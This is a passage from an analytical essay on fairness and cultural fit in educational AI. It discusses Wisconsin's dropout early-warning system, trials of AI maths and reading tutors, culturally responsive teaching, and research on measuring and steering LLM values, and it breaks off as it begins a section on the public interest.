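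The American philosopher Nancy Fraser separates redistribution, which concerns who gets what, from recognition, or equal standing. Fraser later added representation, meaning who has a say in the decisions. (AI researchers often use the same word for how a system portrays people, which in Fraser's scheme is a matter of recognition.)

Fraser's overall standard is parity of participation, which requires social arrangements that let all adult members of a society deal with one another as peers. People need enough resources to do so, and institutions mustn't treat some kinds of people as worth less. Fraser gives the example of a black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop, a problem that more money wouldn't solve.

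Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, apply this standard to systems that produce text and images. Developers who worry about how a model portrays a group usually try to make the portrayal more accurate. Engelmann and Susser reply that someone has to decide what the group is really like, that its members often disagree about this, and that even an accurate portrayal can help keep a group subordinate. They cite research on image searches in which "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. The results roughly matched the makeup of American hospital staff, but arguably reinforced the lower status of women. If an algebra tutor's word problems always made the engineer a man and the cleaner a woman, its supplier might defend them with employment statistics. On this view, the statistics don't address the complaint that girls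 may come to seem less suited to engineering.

The standard also rules out some demands for recognition. A group can't claim respect for a practice that lowers the standing of people inside or outside the group. If some parents wanted the tutor to give girls easier problems because their tradition expects less of girls, the school could refuse.

Parity of participation is much less useful as a test to put in a contract. Fraser wrote that "it cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method", and Engelmann and Susser agree that people have to debate it in public. The standard is also hard to apply in schools because it is about adults. Children aren't their teachers' peers, so one has to apply it indirectly, perhaps by asking whether a system lets pupils treat one another as equals now and prepares them to do so later.

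A buyer can still partly test for equal standing by checking whether a tutor marks a dialect as an error, whether classmates can see who is on the remedial track, and whether pupils find the labels given to them degrading. Failing these tests would be good evidence that pupils don't have equal standing, though passing wouldn't prove that they do. To test for representation, the buyer can check whether students and parents have any power to change or stop the system.

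Black high-school students in Wisconsin have made a complaint about recognition. Writing in The Markup (2023), a news outlet that investigates technology, they described their shock at learning that the state gave every pupil a green, yellow or red mark for the risk of dropping out, based partly on race. They said that this felt wrong and that the algorithm was often mistaken. Researchers can check the claim about mistakes, but the objection that the practice felt wrong would stand even if a red mark brought a pupil the best tutors in the state.

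### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012, partly to narrow a racial gap in graduation rates. In 2019–20, over 94% of white students graduated from high school on time, compared with 75% of Black students. Each year DEWS estimated every middle-school student's chance of graduating on time from more than 40 facts, including test scores, race, family income and the make-up of the school. About 11% of students had estimates clearly below 78.5% and were labelled high-risk. High-school counsellors used the labels to decide which new students to look at first.

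Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared DEWS predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened to them. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. DEWS sorted students well, ranking a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen non-graduate four times in five (an AUC of 0.80). Still, most of the students it labelled high risk graduated, some of them perhaps because the label brought them help.

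DEWS scores were too pessimistic about all students, but less so about non-white students. In that sense the system was more accurate for non-white students, which put them at a disadvantage. Among students whose true chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first, although both groups needed help equally. Perdomo and colleagues found the same problem for disabled students and those from poor families. A system can therefore work better for a disadvantaged group, by one reasonable measure, and still direct help to others first.

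To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-off. Students whose estimates differ by a fraction of a point are much alike apart from the label, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cut-off |
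|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Five points would be a large effect, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. They fit less well with a warning from Madaio and colleagues that calling students "at risk" becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy once teachers see them that way. If that had happened on a large scale, the high-risk label would have lowered graduation rates, but a fall of more than two points looks unlikely. The comparison only covers students near the cut-off, so it can't show how the label affected students with much worse scores, or whether DEWS changed how a whole school treated its students.

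It is also unclear what the schools did with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave the schools no prescriptive guidance on how to respond, and nobody systematically recorded what help the students got.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed a prediction for each child. They trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as a school's size, its average maths score or the local median income. They tested both on about 40,000 students. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of those identified by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those identified by the school-level model.

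Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. They assume that a programme adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate. A Wisconsin year group has about 65,000 students, so 11% is 7,150, and the programme would produce about 360 extra graduates whichever model chose the students. The result changes if the programme instead enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise have dropped out to graduate. The full model then leads to about 350 extra graduates and the school-level model to about 290. The researchers have some reason to prefer their assumption. The students whom the school-level model chose had better attendance and test scores, so they were closer to graduating and may have been easier to help.

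Choosing by school overlooks struggling students in good districts. About a tenth of the test students were outside the school-level model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But the simpler model needs less data about children, and it allows remedies that can't be given to one child at a time, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and over 90% of the students at those schools qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working with whole schools or districts is "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

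It would also remove the red mark beside a child's name, which addresses part of the students' complaint. But race would still enter the calculation, because the district's racial make-up is one of the model's inputs. A school can also carry a stigma. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their result to places such as New York City, because it depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts divide rich from poor.

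Early-warning systems have had some measurable benefits elsewhere. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools that adopted a system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the systems in this trial also reduced course failure.

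The Wisconsin case supports the structural critique in one important respect. The state lacked a reliable way to help the students who needed it. It could already identify those students, so more accurate predictions would have added little.

### Who gains from AI tutors?

A tutor provides some of that help itself, so the natural test is which students learn more. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes spent half their maths lessons using Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly responds with leading questions instead of answers. Pairs of students shared a device while a teacher led the lesson. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

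Stronger students gained more, by 0.195 for each standard deviation they started above the average. If the relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. On the same assumption, the very weakest students learned slightly less than they would have in ordinary lessons, though few students started that far behind and the estimate is rough.

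Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economics trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test but 1,423 in the balanced panel, which normally means students with results from both rounds. If the missing students were mostly weak, the gap may differ from the estimate. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that the tool helped strong students most, call this common in educational technology, and suspect that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills hold weaker students back.

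A trial in England found no such pattern by income. *Medly*, an AI tutoring platform, helps pupils prepare for GCSE science, which they sit at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an effect of 0.28 standard deviations for pupils who qualify for the Pupil Premium and 0.35 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the samples in the three sciences added up to only 644. The tutor raised scores by just two or three marks in each subject, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups ran from −2.25 to 3.39 marks, so one group could have gained far more than the other without the trial detecting it.

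A tutor that works no better for weaker students can still narrow a gap if they are the ones who get it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen students in daily remedial maths sessions used Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of other students in the trial, and the estimated effect of a full year's active participation was 0.14 standard deviations. The gain presumably brought them a little closer to classmates who didn't need remedial sessions. The AI may not have caused it, because Khan Academy has produced similar gains without the AI tutor.

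Intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt exercises and hints to each student, have a longer record. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) combines results from American schools. In studies aimed at low achievers, the average effect was 0.27 standard deviations, based on 21 estimates. For students in poverty the average was 0.30, but the confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 0.98, which is too wide for a buyer to tell whether the systems help or harm these students.

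Many students barely use the tutors they are given. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with elementary-school children. Nearly half of those who worked on their own never used it, even though the schools set aside time, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having an adult there to encourage them added one to four minutes a week, and reading scores didn't improve. According to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), the children who logged on were more likely to be doing well already and less likely to be in special education. In Tennessee, the median student messaged Khanmigo in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

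Regular use doesn't guarantee equal gains either. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes completed the full 12 hours, and the strongest students still benefited most. A school therefore needs results for all of its lowest-scoring students who were offered the tutor, because a supplier that reports only on regular users may leave out the students the school is most worried about.

Schools also differ in how well they can teach with AI or about it. Donald (2026), in *AI and Inequalities in Schools*, cites a Royal Society survey of teachers. Around 42% of those in schools with many pupils on free school meals said that teaching didn't address AI literacy at all, compared with 33% in schools with fewer such pupils. Donald, who chairs the Department for Education's Science Advisory Council, wants every evaluation to examine whether a tool works differently for disadvantaged groups.

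Dieterle, Dede and Walker (2022), in *The cyclical ethical effects of using artificial intelligence in education*, explain how unequal access could reinforce itself. If models work less well for students who can't get online, because those students are missing from the data, teachers who rely on the models make worse decisions about them, which affects what they go on to learn and do. In 2018, about 30% of American public-school pupils had no internet connection at home or no device good enough for distance learning. That figure predates the pandemic and is probably lower now, but a model can keep using old data for years.

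### Measure it, or refuse it?

Critics of fairness measures also need them. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and colleagues argued that computing can help reformers by diagnosing injustice, making people state vague goals precisely, showing what technology can't fix, and drawing renewed attention to old problems. The Wisconsin study, which Abebe later co-wrote, is a good example. An ordinary calibration check, comparing what the same score meant for different groups, revealed that white students came ahead of others who were equally at risk, a problem with an ordinary repair. The same data also gave the state a reason to spend less effort on prediction and more on its poorest schools.

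Kizilcec and Lee can reply that their idea of equity of impact already goes beyond equal performance. It requires a gap between groups to close, and a tutor with identical error rates for every group can fail to close it. Madaio and colleagues accept that finding performance gaps may be a good start, but they fear that researchers will stop there, because it is easier to publish work on gaps and fix them than to address whether a system should exist.

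They think some systems are unjust even if they work equally well for every group. They point to campaigners who got predictive policing banned in Los Angeles, and to students who have organised against exam proctoring. They don't think more diverse design teams or more consultation would be enough in such cases, because the people in charge would keep the power to decide.

The case for refusal is strongest when a system only watches, sorts or punishes. A university that drops automated proctoring can set open-book exams, and no student loses any teaching. The case is much weaker when the system teaches. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, and fewer than two-thirds of students finish junior secondary school. If the trial's estimate is right, refusing Guided Learning would have left the average student's maths score a quarter of a standard deviation lower.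 Refusing it only to keep the gap small would be levelling down, since even students who started well below average probably gained a little.

The critics can answer that a cheap tutor gives governments an excuse not to hire teachers. The Sierra Leone trial doesn't show that the tutor could replace teachers, since they prepared and led the lessons. Rori, the Ghanaian maths tutor, comes closer to replacing them, because students work through problems with it in study hall, as Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* describes. But those students also had schools and teachers. The strongest claim for AI tutors, that they can help children who have no teacher, needs to be tested in a trial with such children. If one succeeds, anyone who opposes using the tutor will have to say when those children will get teachers.

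Wisconsin has in effect rejected its own system. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew DEWS on 12 October 2023, calling this a pause while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students. In 2024–25, 92% of students graduated on time, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. This gives opponents of DEWS little evidence so far, because students who graduated on time in 2025 were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the system was still running and their counsellors could see their scores. The first year group to start high school without new eighth-grade scores will graduate in about 2028.

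## How can a system respect students' cultures, and how is that tested?

In the Ghanaian district where families speak Dagbani at home, an AI tutor could raise every child's maths score by the same amount, and parents could still object that it disregards their culture. To respond, a developer has to find out what the parents mean by "culture", because people use the word for at least four different things.

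| | What a designer can change | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Which languages and dialects the tutor understands and uses | Errors that native speakers find; marks for the same answer in two languages |
| Factual knowledge | Names, places, history and examples | Share of questions about local life that it answers correctly |
| Norms of teaching and communication | Whether pupils work alone or together, how bluntly it corrects them, how it addresses them | Ratings from local teachers and pupils; learning in a trial |
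| Moral values | What it advises when, say, a girl's ambitions clash with her parents' wishes | How closely its answers match those of a chosen population |

Buyers can infer little about a system's overall cultural fit from its success in one area. An AI tutor might write faultless Dagbani and set every problem in a Tamale market, yet make children work alone where they normally solve problems together. Researchers often test for cultural alignment, the match between a model's outputs and the values or norms of a specified population. Cultural alignment matters less for an algebra tutor, which rarely has to give moral advice, than for a chatbot that helps with history essays or career plans.

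### What educationists ask for

Culturally responsive teaching uses students' own knowledge, language and ways of communicating as a basis for learning. The theory is older than LLMs, and it requires more than putting familiar names in word problems.

Gloria Ladson-Billings studied eight teachers whom parents and principals considered excellent with Black pupils. In *Toward a Theory of Culturally Relevant Pedagogy* (1995), she set three criteria for culturally relevant teaching: pupils should succeed academically, stay at ease in their own culture, and learn to question the social order around them. Two of the teachers used pupils' culture to teach the ordinary curriculum. One taught rhyme schemes and figurative language with rap lyrics, and the other let pupils write in their home dialect and then translate into standard English. In 2014, Ladson-Billings complained that many schools had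 reduced the idea to a few extra books or a Kwanzaa celebration and no longer taught pupils to question the social order.

Django Paris (2012), in *Culturally Sustaining Pedagogy*, worried that a teacher could use a home language as a bridge and then abandon it. The algebra tutor would do this if it explained things in Urdu only until a pupil's English was good enough, which would do nothing to sustain the pupil's Urdu. A tutor built to Paris's standard would keep teaching some algebra in Urdu, and a tester would check at the end of the year whether the pupil could explain an equation in both languages. Paris doesn't want teachers to sustain everything, though. Paris and Samy Alim (2014) pointed out that hip-hop, which many teachers using this approach build on, can also carry sexism and homophobia.

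The demand that pupils learn to question the social order is the hardest to build into a product. A tutor could have them use algebra to work out whether their town's bus fares favour richer districts, and a buyer could count such exercises, though some buyers wouldn't want any.

### Culturally aware tutors

Researchers began studying the role of culture in tutoring software in the 2000s. Emmanuel Blanchard helped start a series of workshops on culturally aware tutoring systems in 2008, and later reviewed ten years of papers from the field's two main conferences. Most of the papers came from rich Western countries, so findings about how students in general use tutoring software were often based on American students.

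In a field study published in 2012, Amy Ogan and colleagues watched pupils in Brazil, Mexico and Costa Rica use an American maths tutor designed for one child at one screen. But the pupils got up, looked at each other's screens and solved problems together.

In a 2015 study, Ogan and colleagues used data from Costa Rica, the Philippines and the United States to model which ways of asking tutoring software for help were associated with learning. They then tested each country's model on data from the other two. The American and Philippine models transferred to each other to some degree, but neither worked for Costa Rica, and the Costa Rican model didn't work for the other two countries. This is probably because Costa Rican pupils got much of their help from classmates, which the software couldn't record. Software using the American model could misclassify a pupil who had just asked a friend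 as one who never seeks help.

Any supplier can run this kind of test because it requires only data from more than one place, not a theory of culture. It also led to an explanation based on what happens in the classroom, which a designer can act on and which is much more useful than a generalization like "Costa Ricans are collectivist."

### An exercise that helped in some countries

A 2017 experiment by René Kizilcec and Geoffrey Cohen is probably the best-known evidence that a teaching aid can work in one culture and fail in another. It involved about 18,000 people from more than 80 countries enrolled in two Stanford online courses. Stanford News' *An 8-minute exercise helps some online learners overcome obstacles* (2017) describes how learners wrote down two good things that could come of the course and two obstacles, then made "if-then" plans, such as making coffee if they were too tired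 to study after work.

On average, the exercise had no substantive effect. But among learners from individualist countries, such as the United States, it raised completion by 32% in one experiment and 15% in the other. Learners from collectivist countries, such as China and India, didn't benefit. These gains are relative, so if ten learners in a hundred would have finished anyway, which is typical of such courses, a 32% gain means about three more finish. The gain reached 78% for learners from individualist countries who faced obstacles they could get round, such as work or family commitments. The exercise didn't help people who lacked time or an internet connection.

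Part of the difference may therefore have little to do with values. Collectivist countries tend to be poorer, and a plan doesn't help when the internet is down for three days. The experiment can show that the exercise worked for one set of countries and not for the other, but those countries differ in many ways besides culture.

Kizilcec and Cohen surveyed attitudes in India and the United States, and e-Literate's *Research in Translation Cultural Limits of Self Regulated Learning* quotes the results. Indian respondents listed more obstacles to getting a good grade (a median of four against three) and were more likely to think that if-then plans oversimplify real life, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Indian respondent would hold this view more strongly than a randomly chosen American about 62 times in 100, so a tutor that inferred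 a student's view from nationality would often be wrong.

The way they sorted countries is outdated. They used an index by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that originated in surveys of IBM employees in 1967 and 1973. Answers that counted towards collectivism included wanting good physical working conditions and chances to develop one's skills, neither of which obviously measures loyalty to a group. Komisarof and Akaliyski explain in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* that a consultancy associated with Hofstede's work replaced the scores in 2023. East Asian countries moved to the middle of the scale or close to the United States, while South Asian countries remained among the most collectivist. The explanation therefore still fits India, but much less clearly fits China. Hofstede had also warned that the scores describe societies, not the people in them.

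Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested several such exercises on a quarter of a million students in 247 courses. The self-regulation exercises increased engagement in the first few weeks but not completion. This doesn't refute the 2017 result, because an average can hide differences between cultures, as it did then. But Kizilcec and colleagues warn that going from a few courses to many can cut the average effect of such exercises by a factor of ten, and they found minimal evidence that machine learning could identify the right exercise for each student. The 2017 study is therefore very weak grounds for personalising a tutor by country.

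### A tutor for ten African languages

Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have too little text to train an LLM, but about three-quarters of them have a dictionary. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (*AFRILANGTUTOR*, 2026) therefore started from dictionaries for ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. They collected 194,792 entries from scanned books and websites, and native speakers checked them. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn entries into conversations between a learner and a tutor, covering topics such as translation, pronunciation and cultural notes.

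Belay and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples, here 37,695 conversations. In direct preference optimisation, it sees pairs of replies and learns to make the better one more likely than the worse. There were about 31,000 pairs, with Gemini writing the better replies and smaller models the worse ones. (The paper's total of 78,900 training examples includes 10,143 that they kept for testing.)

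GPT-5.2 judged the results on four criteria:

- Does the reply do what the learner asked, at the right level?
- Does it teach, with explanations and examples, or just give the answer?
- Is the language correct and culturally authentic, including idioms and forms of respect?
- Is it well organised, natural and encouraging?

Llama's average score rose from 58.5% to 69.9%, and Gemma's from 59.9% to 65.9%. The largest gain was Llama's in Amharic, from 53.0% to 68.5%. On another measure, text overlap with a model answer, the finished Gemma tutor scored higher than the finished Llama tutor (35.9 against 30.0). A buyer with only one of these measures would have picked Llama using the first or Gemma using the second.

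The scores also combine culture with other qualities, so a reply that taught a beginner the wrong way to address an elder could still score well for being clear, complete and friendly. Native speakers checked 100 samples of the generated material for each language, which is some protection, but LLMs did most of the writing and judging. The study scored the tutor's replies but didn't measure whether anyone learnt Yoruba from them.

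The tutor is designed for beginners who speak English, and it explains things in English. It might be very useful to a British teenager who wants to talk to her grandmother in Lagos, but it wouldn't help a child in Lagos who wants to learn fractions in Yoruba. Belay and colleagues do plan to generate materials in the African languages themselves. They also tested four models that other researchers had trained specially on African languages. These scored only 32% to 41%, worse than every general model they tested. Belay and colleagues think this is partly because the task was to teach English speakers. If so, a model's skill in a language is a poor guide to how well it can teach that language to people who don't speak it.

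### Measuring a model's values

For moral values, researchers usually start with the World Values Survey, in which people in over 100 countries have answered the same questions since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to map countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as faith, obedience and national pride, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as putting security first and being wary of other people, to self-expression values.

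The simplest test is to give a model the survey questions and compare its answers with a country's averages. However, models often refuse to answer or choose a score near the middle of the scale. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B refused 10% of questions when told to answer as a person from a given country, and 30% when also given a detailed profile. Qwen 3 4B answered 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40% of cases.

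They therefore turned the questions into dilemmas. Instead of asking how important religion is, they had the model imagine that its company might replace religious holidays with ones that staff choose for themselves, and decide whether to support the change. They didn't wait for a written answer. They read off the model's internal scores for the two options, $z_+$ for the secular one and $z_-$ for the traditional one, and calculated

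$$P = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

which is close to 1 if the model leans secular and close to 0 if it leans traditional. To check that the dilemmas measured what they were supposed to, they gave both the survey questions and matching dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam. For six of the ten topics, people's survey answers went with their choices. The dilemmas on the other four may be measuring something else.

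Dang, Kieu and Masud then tried to change the values by steering, which requires no retraining. They ran each practice dilemma through the model twice, first with the secular option attached and then with the traditional one, and recorded the numbers inside the network. The average difference between the two sets of numbers gives a direction, $v$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the network's numbers while the model answers a new question pushes it towards secular choices, and subtracting it pushes the model towards traditional ones.

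Steering worked, but moving the three models along one axis also shifted them along the other by 0.72 to 0.81 times as much. Adding a written description of the country reduced this to between 0.53 and 0.74. If a religious school steered its essay tutor towards more respect for faith and parental authority, the tutor would probably also shift towards survival values that the school may not want. In this study, those values include distrust of other people and the view that homosexuality is never justifiable.

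The two axes are also correlated across countries (0.47), so the models may have learned a real pattern. But a correlation between national averages doesn't mean that the values go together in each person. Many devout people trust their neighbours, and a tutor that couldn't represent them would misrepresent the culture it was supposed to match.

All three models were small, with three or four billion parameters, and larger ones may keep the axes further apart. Combining steering with a country profile also lowered the score of the most steerable model, Gemma 3 4B, from 61% to 53% on a test of general knowledge, which is a large loss of accuracy for a tutor.

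### Whose values, and in what situation?

A national average may be the wrong target. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re³Culture, a dataset of responses from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard values questionnaires. They also chose realistic situations that they thought people in their culture would handle in their own way, ranked the values at stake, and wrote what one should do. They did this once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expects.

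People within a culture varied a great deal. On one questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups in the same culture, such as age groups or regions, was 0.306, and the average difference between cultures was 0.354. These four cultures have a good deal in common, so comparing, say, Japan and Mexico might show a larger difference. Still, designers tuning a tutor to "Korean values" would need to decide which Koreans' values to use.

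The questionnaires were also poor predictors of what people would put first in a real situation. When Yao and colleagues used a person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a given case, they were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the error may come from the LLM that matched the values participants had selected to the questionnaire's categories. But priorities also changed with the topic. On law and social justice, people gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction, while on personal life choices they gave three times as much weight to self-direction. A careers chatbot that deferred to authority because the national survey average is traditional could give advice that few people in the country would give.

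Two cheaper ways for developers to learn a community's values look unreliable. One is to train on users' ratings. In a dataset of conversations about values and controversies, only 11% of people's explanations for preferring a reply mentioned agreement with its values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness. A supplier that trained its AI tutor on Korean pupils' ratings would mostly learn what they found helpful. The other way is to have an LLM play members of the community. Yao and colleagues found that these simulated people were less varied than real ones and mostly resembled adults under 45. In Singapore, the simulated people matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than members of smaller groups such as Eurasians.

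### Why trivia tests aren't enough

Many tests of a model's cultural competence are quizzes about food, festivals and customs. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests treat culture as trivia and miss how people behave towards each other. Korean speakers, for example, choose verb endings according to the listener's status. A chatbot that replies "Good question!" in informal Korean may be rude even if it makes no grammatical or factual error. One Korean user, who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant, felt a bit offended when it dropped the polite forms. Neither a quiz about Korean festivals nor a maths test in Korean would catch this.

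Oh and colleagues also criticize questionnaires, citing research in which rewording a prompt in ways that shouldn't matter changed a model's survey answers as much as telling it to answer from the perspective of another culture. They object to using language as a stand-in for culture, because people in many cultures speak Spanish and many Singaporeans use several languages a day. They think culture affects even tests that look neutral. In one analysis, 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for LLMs, required culturally sensitive knowledge.

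As a remedy, this position paper proposes designing tests with the people who will use the system and checking every part of a test for cultural assumptions. It doesn't try out this approach, which would cost far more than a quiz. Quizzes are cheap, and anyone can check the answers. A model that can't name a country's main exams shouldn't be advising school-leavers there, even if it is polite. Quizzes work as a minimum standard, but they are misleading when a supplier presents one as proof of cultural competence.

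Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited two general tests that affect which models developers choose. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, has 4,326 factual questions, of which 128 are about Colombia. One contributor wrote 117 of those 128, all asking when a Colombian municipality was founded. Without the Colombian questions, about 5% of the test concerns the Global South. The other test, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76% were in English, though only about 26% of internet users are English speakers. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each.

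These counts are the strongest part of the audit. Zahra and colleagues also scored every SimpleQA question from 0 to 2 on six cultural failings, such as assuming a Western point of view or ruling out oral knowledge. The average total was 1.78 out of 12. They then wrote 50 questions about oral traditions, non-Western science and similar topics, which averaged 0.64, and they present the gap as evidence that the scoring can recognise culturally inclusive questions. But 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap comes from a single item, reliance on English-language sources, where every SimpleQA question got 1 and every one of their own got 0. On the other five items together, the two sets differ by only 0.14. Two human raters disagreed badly on three of the six items, even after discussing their differences. A school shouldn't use this scoring to accept or reject a product yet, but it could do what Zahra and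 colleagues did with Colombia and read the questions behind any claim about how many countries a test covers.

### Guessing a culture or imposing one

A tutor that adapts to a student's presumed culture may stereotype the student, but if it doesn't adapt, it treats everybody the way its makers find normal, which imposes their culture on students who don't share it.

*AI-Agents for Culturally Diverse Online Higher Education Environments* (Sun, Craig and colleagues, 2025) proposes tutors that would remember a student's cultural background, read facial expressions through a camera, and adjust their own eye contact and gestures to suit the student. The paper is right that a thumbs-up is friendly in some places and offensive in others. But such a tutor has to decide what a student's culture is and how its teaching should change as a result. When researchers gave LLMs a one-word label for the race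 of an essay's author, the feedback shifted in stereotyped ways. A tutor with a memory could repeat the same mistake in every lesson.

A system designed without considering culture can still contain cultural assumptions. The American maths tutor had no cultural settings, but it was designed for children working alone.

Guessing pupils' preferences from their home language may gain little. In the school where a quarter of pupils speak Urdu at home, suppose 60% of those pupils and 40% of the others would rather work in pairs. If the tutor has everyone work alone, it goes against the wishes of 45% of pupils. If it puts only the Urdu speakers in pairs, it still goes against the wishes of 40%, and it sorts children by ethnicity in front of their classmates. Asking each pupil would work much better than either approach.

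Guesses about a pupil based on their group are safer where groups differ sharply. Nearly all pupils from Urdu-speaking homes understand some Urdu, so offering it to them is reasonable. But a school may have recorded a family as Urdu-speaking when they speak Punjabi or Pahari at home, as many British families with roots in Pakistan do.

Cultures also contain minorities of their own. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that when a state defers to a group's traditions, it often defers to the older men who speak for the group, at the expense of its girls and women. If the school asks community leaders what the tutor should teach about careers, they may say that girls should aim for work near home. Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin judged other cultures from the outside and overlooked women who argue for equality from within their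 own religious traditions. Her reply is a good reason for the school to ask those women, rather than treat the leaders' answer as the view of the whole culture.

Students also benefit from learning about the world beyond their own culture. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, so adults shouldn't close off choices that children will want to make for themselves later. A tutor that took every example from a pupil's own neighbourhood would be easy to relate to but would teach her less about the world. Critics of Feinberg point out that no upbringing keeps every option open. Teaching in the default culture closes off options too, since a child who learns all her mathematics in English will find it hard to teach it in Dagbani later. The argument supports offering both a home-language option and examples from elsewhere, and a buyer could set a minimum for each.

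### Students, teachers or local writers

Instead of letting the software guess, a school can let students choose, put teachers in charge, or commission content from local writers.

Letting students choose settings such as language avoids the need to guess their cultural identity. A pupil can pick Urdu for a hard topic and English for revision. After the 2017 experiment, Kizilcec similarly suggested that learners in collectivist cultures might respond better to personal goals they had set themselves. But a thirteen-year-old may avoid Urdu because classmates can see the screen, many users never change a default, and pupils can choose only from the options that developers have built.

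Teachers know things about a class that no menu can cover, such as who works well together and who hates being praised aloud. *Guideline 3*, a checklist for language teachers, advises them to state which variety of a language they want when they ask AI for feedback, so that it doesn't correct everything towards the dominant standard. This takes seconds and probably helps. But teachers are busy, many don't share their pupils' culture, they hold stereotypes too, and a teacher's wrong guess applies to the whole class at once.

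Local writers are the best remedy for missing facts and examples because they don't depend on what an LLM knows, but they are also the slowest and most expensive. The dictionary method behind AfriLangTutor could cut the cost if native speakers check much more than a sample. Local people may also disagree about what to include. The Colombian questions show how far one contributor's interests can shape a collection, and a committee of headmasters might leave out as much as a company in California would. Indigenous communities may also claim control over how anyone uses their stories and language, which is part of the question of who decides.

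Each remedy suits a different part of culture. Pupils seem best placed to choose the language, teachers the working habits, and local writers the examples. None of these remedies works well for moral values. If a pupil chooses the tutor's values, the tutor will agree with her, but if a teacher or local committee chooses, it imposes its own values on everyone else, as a government can by law. Oh and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can explain the range of views within and between societies, which is harder than reproducing one average. Explaining that range would also be better teaching when an essay topic is contested.

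The school could test the language menu on its own. It could offer the Urdu option in half of its maths classes, chosen at random, and give some of those classes headphones and screens that neighbours can't see. At the end of the year it would compare algebra scores and check how many pupils could explain an equation in Urdu. If pupils used Urdu much more when nobody could see, the menu alone wasn't giving them a free choice.

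## What makes an educational AI system serve the public interest?

A school can let each pupil choose between Urdu and English, but it will probably buy one AI tutor for everybody, with money from taxpayers who will never use the tutor. Whether that purchase serves the public interest depends on what "public interest" means. Political theorists define it in three main ways, which can lead to different contracts.

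### Three accounts of the public interest

Suppose a supplier offers a school authority a discount of £5 per pupil, but only if the supplier can train its next model on the work of all 100,000 pupils. Most parents don't mind, but a tenth object so strongly that each would pay £30 to prevent it.

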